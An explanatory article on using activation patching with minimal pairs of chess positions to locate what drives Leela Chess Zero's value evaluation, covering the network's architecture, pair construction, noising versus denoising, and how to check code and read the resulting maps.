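# Activation patching between near-identical chess positions to find what drives Leela Chess Zero's evaluation

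## Leela's network, its value output and the idea of patching

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that volunteers modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and its tree search runs that network on many positions that might arise later in the game. Interpretability researchers use activation patching to study how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They copy internal values from a network's run on one input into its run on another and measure how much the output changes. If the two inputs are chess positions that differ in one pawn, the technique can help find which parts of the network carry the pawn's influence.

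Interpretability researchers mostly leave out the search and run the network once per position. From here on, "Leela" means the network without search, which still plays strongly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) cites a bot on the chess site Lichess that plays using only a Leela network's move output and has held ratings above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

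We can compare the starting position, with White to move, to the same position without White's pawn on e2, the square in front of the king. For each position, Leela outputs the probabilities that the player to move will win, draw or lose. As a made-up example, the win probability might be 20% with the pawn and 5% without it. Removing a pawn does lower Leela's evaluation for the side that loses it, by an amount that depends on the pawn. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), a white centre pawn is worth about as much as a black edge pawn, a white edge pawn a bit less and a black centre pawn a bit more.

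The two inputs differ on one of the 64 squares, but after fifteen layers the win estimates are fifteen points apart. In which layers, and on which squares, is the difference represented?

Several kinds of chess knowledge could explain the drop. Material is the total value of the pieces and pawns each side has left, with a queen worth more than a rook and a rook more than a pawn. A threat is something a player could do next if the opponent ignored it, such as capturing an undefended piece or giving checkmate. King safety is how hard the king is to attack, which depends a lot on the pawns in front of it. Removing the e2 pawn affects all three, so even this simple pair of positions mixes several effects. White is a pawn down and the king on e1 has lost its cover, but White's queen and bishop can also get out faster.

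### From the board to 64 vectors

Most published patching on Leela uses one network, T82-768x15x24h, which was the strongest officially supported model when Jenner and colleagues began their project. It is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and its name gives its dimensions: 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. Published parameter counts differ, but the difference doesn't affect patching. Jenner and colleagues count 109 million, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give about 95 million for the same network.

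Leela represents a position as 64 tokens, one for each square, much as a language model represents text as a row of tokens. This makes patching convenient, because a researcher can pick out the numbers that belong to a particular square after a particular layer, such as e2 after layer 5. Each square's input includes twelve on/off flags for what stands on it, one for each of the six piece types on either side. The sides are labelled "own" and "opponent" rather than White and Black, and the board is turned so that the player to move is always at the same end. Other entries, repeated on every square, describe the whole position, such as castling rights (whether a king and rook may still make their special joint move). Sandmann and colleagues count 112 entries of these kinds per square in the original network. Another 64 entries mark which squares a chess piece of any type could reach from this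 one in a single move on an empty board. A learned map then turns these 176 numbers into the 768 that enter the first layer.

That map works on each square separately, so with the missing pawn, the two runs differ only in the e2 token before the first layer. Removing White's rook from a1, however, also stops White from castling on that side, so one castling flag has to change on all 64 squares.

### How the difference spreads

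Each layer reads and updates the vectors for the 64 square tokens, which are together called the residual stream. Squares exchange information through attention. For each square, an attention head computes 64 weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted average of information from all the squares. A small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. Attention in Leela runs in all directions, unlike in many language models, where a token can't draw on later tokens. Information can therefore pass between a1 and h8 both ways in the same layer. Leela's older convolutional networks passed information between neighbouring squares, so it took at least seven steps to get from h8 to a1, as Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains. The transformer needs only one layer, after which traces of the missing pawn could in principle be anywhere on the board.

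Leela also has a component of its own, smolgen, which makes the spread harder to follow. An ordinary head gets its weight between two squares by comparing their two tokens. Smolgen adds a second term:

weights = softmax(q·k/√32 + s)

The head computes q from the receiving square and k from the sending square, each a vector of 32 numbers. Softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one, and s is a number that depends on the whole board. To get s, the network compresses all 64 tokens into one short vector, then expands it into a 64-by-64 grid of extra scores for each head. This was meant to let distant squares influence each other strongly in an open position and weakly when pawns block the lines. The mechanism, called smolgen, lets a network play as well as one 50% larger, though it runs about 10% slower.

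Because of smolgen, patching a pawn on e2 can alter how strongly b7 draws on g2, though neither square has anything to do with the pawn. Perhaps this doesn't happen often when only one pawn changes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of whole-board term, called Geometric Attention Bias, and reports that it responds mainly to broad features such as the stage of the game, and much less to where individual pieces stand. That finding comes from the paper's own models, so extending it to T82 is a reasonable guess. Jenner and colleagues mostly set smolgen's separate effect aside and work with the combined attention weights.

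The other oddity is layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. Most recent transformers normalise only the copy that each sublayer reads and leave the residual stream alone, so that the stream is a plain running sum of everything the layers have written into it. Leela normalises the stream itself, twice in every layer. In the form that Sandmann and colleagues give, with h for the token on one square:

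h′ = LayerNorm(α·h + attention output)

h_next = LayerNorm(α·h′ + feed-forward output), with α ≈ 2.34

Each of the thirty normalisations rescales the information an early layer adds to a square's token about the missing pawn, by a factor that depends on everything else in that token. This makes it harder to split the final vector into one contribution per layer. It causes much less trouble for patching, because patching swaps in a complete token that the network produced at the same depth, and the later normalisations act on it as usual. Jenner and colleagues report that the normalisation was no obstacle in any of their experiments.

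### Two heads on one body

After the last layer, separate output heads read the same 64 tokens. The value head produces the win, draw and loss probabilities:

1. One learned map, the same for every square, reduces each token from 768 numbers to 32.
2. The head joins the 64 short vectors, in board order, into a single vector of 2,048 numbers.
3. A small network compresses these to 128 numbers and then to three scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

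Like AlphaZero, Leela's networks before July 2019 predicted a single number that counted a draw as half a win, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). That number is the same for a dead draw and for a position where both sides have equal winning chances. Predicting wins, draws and losses separately lets a researcher see whether a missing pawn turned wins into draws or draws into losses.

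Going by the layer sizes, the value head has fewer than 300,000 weights, less than one per cent of the network. Nearly all the computation that evaluates the position must therefore happen in the shared body, which is where patching is applied.

The head concatenates the 64 short vectors instead of averaging them, so it can weight a signal on g1 differently from the same signal on a6. The value head in the *Chessformer* models first averages the 64 tokens, which weights every square equally and discards its location. A map of the squares that matter to one network's value output may therefore not hold for a network with a different head.

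The policy head, which outputs a probability for each legal move, is built on another plan. It computes a "source" vector and a "target" vector for every square, and the score of a move is the product of the source vector where the piece starts and the target vector where it lands. No other square's final token enters that score. (Other squares still affect the move's probability, since the softmax compares all legal moves with each other.)

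This difference between the policy and value heads affects how to interpret patching results. If patching the best move's destination square in the last layers sharply lowers that move's probability, the effect is predictable from the policy head's architecture alone. All 64 squares feed into the value head by the same route, so if one square dominates late in the network, that is a result of training.

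Jenner and colleagues use the policy head in the body of their paper and move the value head to an appendix, because the two share nearly all their computation and should respond alike. That is a reasonable first expectation, but the two outputs can disagree. Sandmann and colleagues collected puzzles in which an intermediate layer favours the right move but the final policy does not. In 97% of these puzzles, the value head, run on the positions after each move, gives the right move a higher win probability than the move the policy prefers. A patching result for the policy output therefore suggests how the value output might respond, but the value output still needs to be measured directly.

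### Removing the history

The original T82 network takes the last eight board states as input, the current one and the seven before it, which made it hard to patch with near-identical positions. Deleting an e2 pawn from only the current board would make the input describe a game in which the pawn vanished without a capture. Deleting it from all eight boards is easy if the pawn never moved, but most other edits would require inventing a plausible history, and Jenner and colleagues wanted to generate thousands of altered positions automatically.

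They tried feeding in zeros for the history, repeating the current board, and making up a legal but meaningless sequence of earlier positions. Leela's output usually hardly changed, but in some positions it changed a great deal for reasons they could not determine. Such changes would ruin an experiment meant to measure the effect of one pawn. So they finetuned the network (trained it a little further) until it behaved the same with and without a history, and used this version, with no history, for all their experiments. The finetuned network matches the original at solving puzzles and in games against it. It is less certain that it also works the same way inside, because the evidence is anecdotal. Some attention heads that they had interpreted before the finetuning still seemed to do the same job afterwards.

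Among later studies, Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the finetuned version, while Sandmann and colleagues use the original network and supply the real history by downloading each puzzle's source game. Only the altered positions they use for patching have no history of their own. "T82" can therefore mean two slightly different sets of weights, so it helps to check which one a result comes from.

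### What changes in BT4

The Leela team has since moved on to larger networks, and newer interpretability work tends to use BT4, from February 2024. It has 15 layers like T82, but 1,024 numbers per square, 32 heads per layer and 191 million parameters. The change to the input is more important for patching. The team had noticed that the first attention layer did little, so from BT3 onwards they gave each square a summary of the entire board before that layer. The network flattens all 64 sets of piece flags into one long vector and gives each square its own learned projection of it.

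BT4's input layer, unlike T82's, therefore mixes information between squares. Removing the pawn on e2 can change all 64 tokens before any attention takes place. Patching only e2 at the bottom of BT4 transfers just part of that difference, so the resulting small effect would be weak evidence of how much the pawn matters.

A similar complication may arise in the last layer. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed BT4's layers into features, which are patterns of activation that often have a recognisable chess meaning. In the last layer they found one feature that fires on every square when the predicted value is above 0.8, and another that does so when it is below −0.8. If all 64 squares carry the evaluation by then, replacing a single token leaves 63 copies in place. T82 may or may not do the same.

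### Patching, and why a probe is not enough

In a basic patch, researchers run Leela on the position without the pawn and save all the activations. They then run it on the full position, but at one chosen place, such as the e2 token after layer 5, they replace the network's activations with the saved ones. The rest of the computation continues as normal and produces a new win probability. If the probability falls from 20% most of the way to 5%, the e2 token at that depth carried information that the estimate depends on. If it stays at 20%, the difference had already moved elsewhere, later layers didn't use it, or other squares held enough of the same information to compensate. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction to see which activations restore an output rather than break it.

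Patching can test whether the network uses a piece of information, which a simpler method, the probe, can't do. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from the activations. McGrath and colleagues used probes in 2022 to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero. A probe trained on Leela's tokens to predict whether White is a pawn down would very likely succeed, since the input contains every piece on the board. But its success would only show that the information is present. The value head might use that information, or it might base its estimate on something else that tends to go along with being a pawn down, like an exposed king.

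*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post that walks through the Jenner paper, warns that a more complex probe may pick up correlations in the data that the network never represents. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and compare the results. Jenner and colleagues did this, and their probe for future moves did far better on the trained network. But Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that with the probe alone he would be "pretty worried about any actual mechanistic claims". Jenner and colleagues also tried subtracting the direction the probe had found from Leela's activations. This often damaged the network's play, but random changes to the activations did about as much damage, so the test could not show whether Leela uses the information the probe found.

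Patching tests more directly whether the network uses a piece of information, because the researcher changes the activations and observes the output. The saved token comes from a run on a real position, so inserting it disturbs the network less than inserting a random vector or zeros would. However, the patched run mixes activations from two runs, and there may be no single position that would produce that mixture.

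In 2020, Vig and colleagues took the idea of patching from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, and used it to study gender bias in language models. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used similar swaps, called interchange interventions, to test whether a network's inner workings match a simpler causal model. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a closely related method, causal tracing, to locate factual associations in GPT models.

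The definition of patching does not require the two inputs to be nearly identical. Jenner's group first tried patching in activations from a random other position in their dataset. Jenner writes in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, that many parts of the network then seemed important, which did not narrow anything down. Two unrelated positions differ in almost everything, so nearly every token carries some difference that matters. The results became much more useful once the group made a small change to the position by hand that altered the best move in a non-obvious way.

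## Choosing two positions that differ in one piece or square

Patching can only reveal the effect of information that differs between the two positions. Suppose the positions differ only in whether a white knight is on f5 or f4. Material is the same in both, so any part of Leela that tracks material should hold much the same numbers in both runs. Patching that part will change almost nothing, however strongly the win estimate depends on material.

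Researchers call the original position clean and the altered one corrupted. From here on, a "minimal pair" is a clean and a corrupted position that differ in one piece or in the square one piece stands on.

### How Jenner's group built its pairs

Jenner and colleagues were looking for signs that Leela works out future moves. To find non-obvious changes to the board automatically, they used a much weaker network as a filter: Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. If an edit changes Leela's choice of move but hardly affects Little Demon 2, the reason is probably something that only the stronger network computes.

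They first used the weak network, Little Demon 2, to choose the clean positions. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, in each of which only one move keeps the player's advantage, and dropped any puzzle where Little Demon 2 gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the solution. They also dropped puzzles where Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, and puzzles where the opponent's reply was not fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, and they are not a typical sample. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the unfiltered puzzles, the opponent's first reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece there.

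For each puzzle, a program then generates corrupted candidates by making one change to the board. It adds a pawn of either colour on an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves a piece other than a pawn to any empty square, whether or not the piece could legally get there. Discarding the illegal positions leaves a few hundred candidates. Jenner and colleagues left out other changes, such as moving pawns or adding knights, because they wanted to keep the search small and these three kinds almost always gave a usable pair.

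Three filters cut the list down:

1. Leela's probability for the previously best move must fall below 10%. If that move is still good, patching has no change to explain.
2. Little Demon 2's log odds for the same move may fall by at most 0.2. Larger falls often had obvious causes, such as an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece would land.
3. Leela's win probability minus its loss probability may rise by at most 0.1. A bigger rise often means that some other move has become extremely good, for instance because the enemy queen now stands where the player can capture it.

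The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)). A drop from 50% to 10% lowers the log odds by 2.2, so Leela's log odds fall by at least that much in every accepted pair. A fall of 0.2 is much smaller, taking a move from 10% to about 8.3%.

From the remaining candidates, the program picks the one that least disturbs Little Demon 2's probabilities for all the moves together. It measures the disturbance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

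JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the weak network's move probabilities in the clean and the corrupted position, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P·log(P/M) over all moves. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they share no move. A moved piece has partly different legal moves in the two positions, so comparing P with Q directly could give an infinite result. Comparing each with their average, M, avoids this.

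In the paper's running example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook delivers checkmate on h4. The two positions differ at h6, which is on the file where the rook gives mate.

Jenner and colleagues call their exact cutoffs somewhat arbitrary, but they chose the filters by looking at example positions and did not adjust them after seeing patching results. Such adjustments might have produced the pattern that the experiment found.

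Each extra condition on a pair leaves fewer usable puzzles. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz adapted the method to puzzles with two roughly equally likely first moves. Each move had to lead to its own clear continuation, and the corrupted position had to work for both. These conditions cut 4,062,423 puzzles to about 600, and in at least half of those the probabilities of the two first moves still differed noticeably. Cruz also lists the inherited thresholds for Little Demon 2 as 5% for the player's moves and 70% for the opponent's reply, while Jenner and colleagues give 10% and 50%, so it is worth checking the code before comparing the two sets of puzzles.

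### Pairs for the move and pairs for the evaluation

This procedure selects pairs in which the best move changes. Only the third filter uses the evaluation, and it limits how far the evaluation may rise without requiring it to change. If the corruption ruins the winning move and leaves nothing as good, Leela's win probability might drop from 90% to 40%. If it also makes a different move win, the probability might stay at 90%. Both pairs would pass every filter, but the second is useless for finding what drives the evaluation, because there is almost no difference to trace, and dividing a patch's effect by so small a difference would give meaningless numbers. The first case is probably more common, since each puzzle originally had only one winning move, and Jenner and colleagues did find sizeable effects on the value head with these pairs.

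To study the value output, a researcher would have to replace the first filter with one that requires the win-minus-loss estimate to change by some minimum amount in either direction. They would also have to remove the third filter, because it excludes pairs in which the player's position improves. Requiring Leela's top move to stay the same would help too, because a change in the evaluation would then be less likely to come from a change in the best move.

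The filter on the weak network is harder to adapt. It could still be used for subtle threats, with Little Demon 2's evaluation replacing its move probabilities. For material, it would reject the clearest examples of what the researcher wants to study, because even a tiny network's evaluation very likely drops when a queen disappears. The candidate changes would also have to include removing pieces, since Jenner's program removes only pawns. The clean positions should come from ordinary games as well as puzzles, with win probabilities far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall.

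The pair designs below for material, threats and king safety are proposals, not published experiments.

### Material

The obvious way to change material is to remove a piece, and some chess researchers define the value of a piece that way. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, give the value of piece x in position P as

v_x = E(P) − E(P∖x)

where E is an engine's evaluation and P∖x is the same position without the piece. They computed this for more than 12 million pieces in grandmaster games, using Stockfish 17, a leading engine that searches ahead. Taking the median pawn as the unit, they got 3.29 for a knight and 3.54 for a bishop, close to the textbook values. Rooks came out at only 3.77 and queens at 5.14, where textbooks give about 5 and 9.

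Tang and colleagues suspect that this happens because Stockfish now ties its scores to the chances of a win, draw or loss. A player who has lost a knight for nothing will probably lose the game, so losing a queen instead can't make the expected result much worse. The same should apply to Leela, which outputs probabilities. If removing a rook and removing a queen both bring the win probability close to zero, the two pairs of positions show similar changes in evaluation, even if Leela represents the two pieces very differently.

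The definition also cannot assign a value to a king, because a position without a king is illegal, or to a piece that shields its own king while the opponent is to move. In a tiebreak game from the 2023 world championship, for example, a black rook on g6 stood between a white piece on e4 and the black king on h7, with White to move. Without the rook, White could capture the king. Tang and colleagues could not compute about 1% of their values, either for this reason or because Stockfish's results varied from run to run, and they did not check whether the missing values bias the rest.

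The main difficulty for patching is that removing a piece changes more than material, as with the e2 pawn. A piece's other roles can affect its value substantially. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict piece values from the whole board, and it estimates a black bishop on g7 at 453 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) when the bishop faces a solid chain of white pawns, and at 950 when it supports an attack.

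A piece can hurt its own side. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, describes a position where a white pawn on f4 helps Black because it obstructs White's checkmates. Spinnato removes pieces in many combinations and averages each piece's effect over all of them, to account for how pieces work together. This average can differ from the effect of removing the piece from the actual position. In an endgame with two white rooks against a black queen, each rook has an average value of 28 percentage points, but removing either one lowers White's win probability by only about 22. Patching compares two particular positions, so the relevant measure is the direct difference between their evaluations.

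Choosing the pair also requires knowing how much Leela's evaluation differs between the two positions, because a piece can affect one engine's evaluation more than another's. In one position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Spinnato found that Stockfish's evaluation depended much more on a white rook than on the black queen, while Leela's evaluation, with search, depended about equally on both.

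A researcher can come closer to changing only the material by removing a piece that has little other effect on the position. In another of Spinnato's examples, a black rook with almost no room to move contributes 0.32 to Black's chances, while White's free rook contributes 0.56 to White's. Removing the restricted rook takes a whole rook of material from Black but few threats. A researcher could also replace a piece with a weaker one, such as a rook with a knight, so that the square stays occupied and no line opens.

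It also helps to use many pairs of positions, removing the same type of piece from different squares. The lost material is then the same in every pair, while the lost threats and shelter vary. Parts of the network where patching has a similar effect in every pair are good candidates for where Leela represents material.

### Threats

Moving an attacker one square can remove a threat without changing the material. Suppose a white rook on e1 attacks an undefended black bishop on e6, and in the corrupted position the rook stands on d1 and attacks nothing. If White is to move, White can take the bishop. If Black is to move, the bishop can move away, so the evaluation will change less, but the change will reflect a threat rather than an immediate capture.

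Moving the rook also changes which file it occupies. To measure the effect of this, a researcher can put the black bishop on a square that the rook attacks from neither e1 nor d1 and compare the two rook positions again. If the evaluation changes as much as before, the difference in the first pair came mostly from the change of file.

A pinned piece can't move without exposing its own king to an enemy bishop, rook or queen. Moving a pinning bishop off the line removes the pin, but it also removes the bishop's alignment with the king, which occurs in many positions without a pin. This matters because *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence in a Searchless Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a different chess network, shifting activations along a direction for alignment changed the value output more than an equal shift along the direction for pins. A better pair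 would move another piece onto the line, so that two pieces stand between bishop and king, which removes the pin but keeps the alignment.

Work on Maia-3, a chess transformer that imitates human players, shows how much can depend on such controls. One of the model's attention heads looked like a fork detector but turned out to deal with knight moves in general, raising the scores of good ones and lowering the scores of pointless ones. The blog post *Fork around and find out part 2* (2026) reports that the head was crucial for knight forks, moves by which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) then tested pawn forks. Switching the head off changed their raw score by only 0.10, compared with an average drop of 2.78 for knight forks.

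The author also tested "hollow" attacks, such as an attack on a rook that can move away. All these tests looked at Maia-3's move output, but the same controls would suit Leela's evaluation. One pair of positions would have a different piece make the same threat, and another would give the attacked piece a defender.

### King safety

To study king safety, a researcher could remove a pawn in front of a castled king, such as the g2 pawn when the king is on g1, and compare the result with removing a pawn on the far wing, such as the one on b2. Both changes remove one pawn, so the difference between the results should mostly reflect the king's lost shelter.

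A b2 pawn with no rook behind it is a safer control than an a2 pawn with a rook on a1. In one opening position that Tang and colleagues analyse, White's pawns on a2 and h2 are worth much less than White's other pawns, because removing either one frees the rook behind it. If the a2 pawn were the control, the freed rook would partly compensate White for losing it, and the loss of the g2 pawn would look worse by comparison than it is.

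Neither position should have the king in check. The blog post *The king token* looked for king safety in a chess transformer's vector for the king's square. It found a signal, but in all the positions where the signal was strongest, the king was in check from queens or rooks. A check is a much simpler fact than a weak shelter, and removing a pawn can easily create a check by opening a line to the king.

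Shelter matters most when the opponent still has a queen to attack with. A two-by-two design makes use of this, with four positions: with and without the g2 pawn, and with and without the enemy queen. If V is Leela's evaluation for the side whose king is on g1, then

interaction = [V(pawn, queen) − V(no pawn, queen)] − [V(pawn, no queen) − V(no pawn, no queen)]

The first bracket is how much the evaluation drops when the pawn is removed with the enemy queen on the board, and the second is how much it drops without the queen. The ordinary value of a pawn is in both brackets and should cancel out, leaving the extra drop from a weak shelter when there is a queen to exploit it. Each bracket is also a minimal pair, so a researcher can patch within each one and compare the results to see which squares and layers matter only when the queen is there.

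Whether the pawn's value cancels depends on the scale. In Spinnato's endgame with two rooks against a queen, removing the white rook on e3 lowers White's win probability from 50% to 27.7% with the black queen on the board, and from 99.7% to 98.3% without the queen. In percentage points, the rook matters about sixteen times as much when the queen is present. In log odds, the two falls are 0.96 and 1.75, so the rook matters more when the queen is absent.

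Deleting Black's queen causes the trouble because it makes White almost certain to win. Removing both queens would avoid most of this trouble by keeping the sides balanced. The positions with and without queens would then differ by two pieces, but the positions in each pawn pair would still differ by only one.

The nearest published design is in the second of the Maia-3 posts. The author deleted the enemy queen, moved the enemy king elsewhere, or did both, to test whether a knight fork's score is just the sum of its two attacks. The score was mostly additive, since the interaction stayed near zero through most of the network and rose to about 1.5 at the end. The author read move scores from the intermediate layers and did no patching.

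The positions were awkward to construct. The king had to be placed on a legal square where it didn't defend the knight's landing square and where the knight's move no longer gave check, even by uncovering an attack from another piece. Deleting the queen didn't always make the knight's move harmless. In the post's example position, the knight gave checkmate with or without the queen.

### Illegal positions, castling and moved pieces

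Removing a piece that shields its own king leaves that side in check. The position is still legal if that side is to move, but illegal if it is the other side's turn. Excluding both cases is sensible, but it leaves out many of the pieces that matter most to king safety, so a study that does so should report how many pairs it excluded.

Spinnato repairs some illegal positions by switching the side to move and scores the rest as draws. Switching sides would ruin a patching experiment on Leela, because it flips the input board and swaps the "own" and "opponent" labels, so nearly every token would differ between the two runs. It is better to drop pairs that contain an illegal position.

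Castling rights cause a less visible version of the same problem. Since a lost castling right changes all 64 tokens, patching only the rook's square in the input transfers just part of the difference. The simplest solution is to use positions where neither side has castling rights. If castling is of interest, a third position, with the rook at home but the right to castle already lost, can separate the two effects. Comparing it with the original shows the value of the right alone, and comparing it with the position that lacks the rook shows the value of the rook alone.

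Removing a piece changes one square, but moving it changes two, so a patch at the input has to cover both. If a white rook is on a1 in the clean position and on a4 in the corrupted one, patching only a1 from the corrupted run into the clean run gives Leela a board without that rook. Patching only a4 gives it a board with a rook on both squares. Either patch would measure the value of a rook rather than the effect of its position.

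Some legal positions rarely occur in games between strong players, such as an early middlegame in which one side has lost its queen for nothing. Leela's estimates for these positions may therefore be less reliable. Removing a pawn or moving a piece by one square usually leaves a position that could have come from a real game.

### How large a difference to require

Leela's evaluations contain errors even for ordinary positions, so a small difference within a pair may have little to do with the piece that changed. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) measured such errors in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* by comparing positions that should have exactly or very nearly the same value. They used a different Leela network from T82 and let it search 400 positions for each evaluation. The evaluation runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

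| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluation differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% |
| Play the move the engine recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Swapping the players probably causes so few errors because Leela's input labels pieces by owner rather than by colour. The error rate for rotated boards may be high partly because the researchers placed the pieces at random, which makes those positions unusual.

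None of the four checks adds or removes a piece. Fluri and colleagues mainly wanted rules that always hold, and an extra piece can sometimes hurt, as Spinnato's pawn on f4 shows. Their results therefore don't measure how well Leela judges a missing pawn, but they do suggest how large a difference in evaluation has to be before it is likely to be meaningful.

The errors are larger without search, which most patching experiments don't use. When Fluri and colleagues reduced the search to a single position, the evaluations before and after the recommended move differed by more than 0.1 in 32.9% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 11.2%. Some of these differences arise because the recommended move is bad, so the figures probably overstate the evaluation's errors somewhat. Still, a difference of 0.05 or 0.1 within a pair could easily be a quirk of the network. Patching could trace where such a difference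 comes from, but the result might have little to do with material, threats or king safety. A minimum difference of about 0.25 would be more cautious but would exclude many pawn removals.

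## Running a patch, step by step

Given a minimal pair, patching takes only a few lines of code. In the pseudocode below, x is the clean position and x′ the corrupted one. The token of square s after layer l is h[l][s] in the clean run and h′[l][s] in the corrupted run.

```
run x,  storing h[l][s]  for every layer l and square s
run x′, storing h′[l][s] for every layer l and square s

for each layer l from 1 to 15:
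    for each square s from a1 to h8:
        tokens = copy of h[l]               # the 64 clean tokens after layer l
        tokens[s] = h′[l][s]                # the patch
        for each layer k from l+1 to 15:
            tokens = layer_k(tokens)        # finish the run
        result[l][s] = value_head(tokens)   # win, draw and loss probabilities
```

Comparing each result with the clean run's output gives a map with one chessboard per layer. Squares are darker where the patch changed the evaluation more.

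A full map takes 15 × 64 = 960 patched runs per pair. Because each run starts from stored tokens and computes only the later layers, the 960 runs take about as much compute as 448 complete ones. Patching the output of every attention head, one at a time, takes another 15 × 24 = 360 runs. This is little compute for a network of this size. Full maps for 22,500 puzzles require 21.6 million patched runs, and Jenner and colleagues report that all their experiments together took about a day on fast hardware. They converted Leela to PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and swapped the activations with nnsight, a tool for overwriting them during a run.

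### Checking the code

A patching bug usually produces a plausible but incorrect map rather than a crash, so a few tests with known answers are worth running.

Replacing a token's activation with its own clean copy must not change the output. If it does, the code is saving activations at one point and inserting them at another, for instance before and after a normalisation.

If the code replaces all 64 tokens after one layer with those from the corrupted run, the output must match that run's output, apart from tiny rounding differences. Everything Leela computes after a layer depends only on those 64 tokens, so nothing of the clean position remains. This should hold at each of the 15 layers. It doesn't hold for smaller parts of the network, because replacing even the outputs of all 24 heads in one layer leaves the clean residual stream in place.

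Both tests can pass even if the squares are mislabelled. Leela's input flips the board when Black is to move, so code that numbers the squares from White's side would patch e7 when the researcher asked for e2. A pair that differs on one square and has the same castling rights can be used to catch this error. In T82, only that square's token differs before the first layer, so patching it there must reproduce the corrupted output, and patching any other square there must leave the output unchanged.

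### Noising and denoising

The pseudocode puts corrupted activations into the clean run, which researchers call noising. Denoising does the reverse, putting clean activations into the corrupted run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe noising as a test of whether the activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it. They stress that the two directions can give very different results.

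Suppose White has a strong attack in the clean position and none in the corrupted one, and Leela puts White's winning chances at 90% and 40%. After some middle layer, the tokens on g6 and h4 both carry a signal that the attack exists. Later layers might need only one of the two signals (an OR) or might need both (an AND). With these made-up numbers, the win probabilities would be:

| Run | Either signal is enough (OR) | Both signals are needed (AND) |
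|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% |
| Corrupted | 40% | 40% |
| Noising g6 alone, or h4 alone | 90% | 40% |
| Noising both | 40% | 40% |
| Denoising g6 alone, or h4 alone | 90% | 40% |
| Denoising both | 90% | 90% |

In the OR case, noising one square at a time finds neither square, because the other still has the signal. Denoising finds both, since restoring either one brings back the 90%. In the AND case, noising one square at a time finds both, and denoising one at a time finds neither.

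Signals can also add up, as they might if Leela totals material across the board. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this an ADDER and shows that patching in either direction detects it. It also notes that most methods for finding circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour, rely on noising and so can't fully recover an OR. Jenner and colleagues use noising too, so their maps may understate the importance of squares that can stand in for each other.

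Noising every pair of squares would reveal such substitutes, but it would take 2,016 patches per layer, or 30,240 for the whole network. Repeating the single-square map in the other direction would take only 960.

For pairs that test the evaluation, the choice of which position to call clean is often arbitrary. If the researcher swaps the labels, the same patch changes from noising to denoising, and an OR becomes an AND. For example, if either of two signals is enough to give White an attack, both must be absent for White to have none. Researchers should therefore report which position supplied the activations and which one the network was running on.

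Denoising a late activation can also miss the earlier steps that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Similarly, a Leela token restored after layer 12 carries the results of twelve layers of computation that drew on the whole board. If restoring it recovers the evaluation, the relevant information had reached that square by layer 12, but Leela may have worked it out elsewhere.

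### Reading a map

Patching the altered square before the first layer always accounts for the entire change in the evaluation, even in an untrained network. The effect usually stays on that square for a few layers, because each layer adds to a token without erasing what was there. If two positions differ by the e2 pawn, a strong early effect on e2 therefore provides no information about how Leela evaluates positions. If a piece stands on different squares in the two positions, this applies to both squares.

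The informative results are the layer at which the altered square's effect begins to fall and the squares where effects then rise. In the e2 example, if patching g1, where the king stands, starts to have an effect after layer 6, then information that depends on the missing pawn has reached the king's square and later layers use it. The map doesn't show what that information is. It could be that the king is exposed or just that a pawn is gone.

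If noising the altered square has a shrinking effect, later layers may have stopped using that square, or other squares may now make up for it. Denoising the same square can help distinguish these cases. If restoring e2 alone still recovers most of the evaluation, later layers are still using it.

In some layers, patching any single square may have little effect. Replacing all 64 tokens in a layer always reproduces the corrupted output, so the information must be spread over several squares or duplicated. The next step is to patch groups of squares, such as the king's square together with its neighbours.

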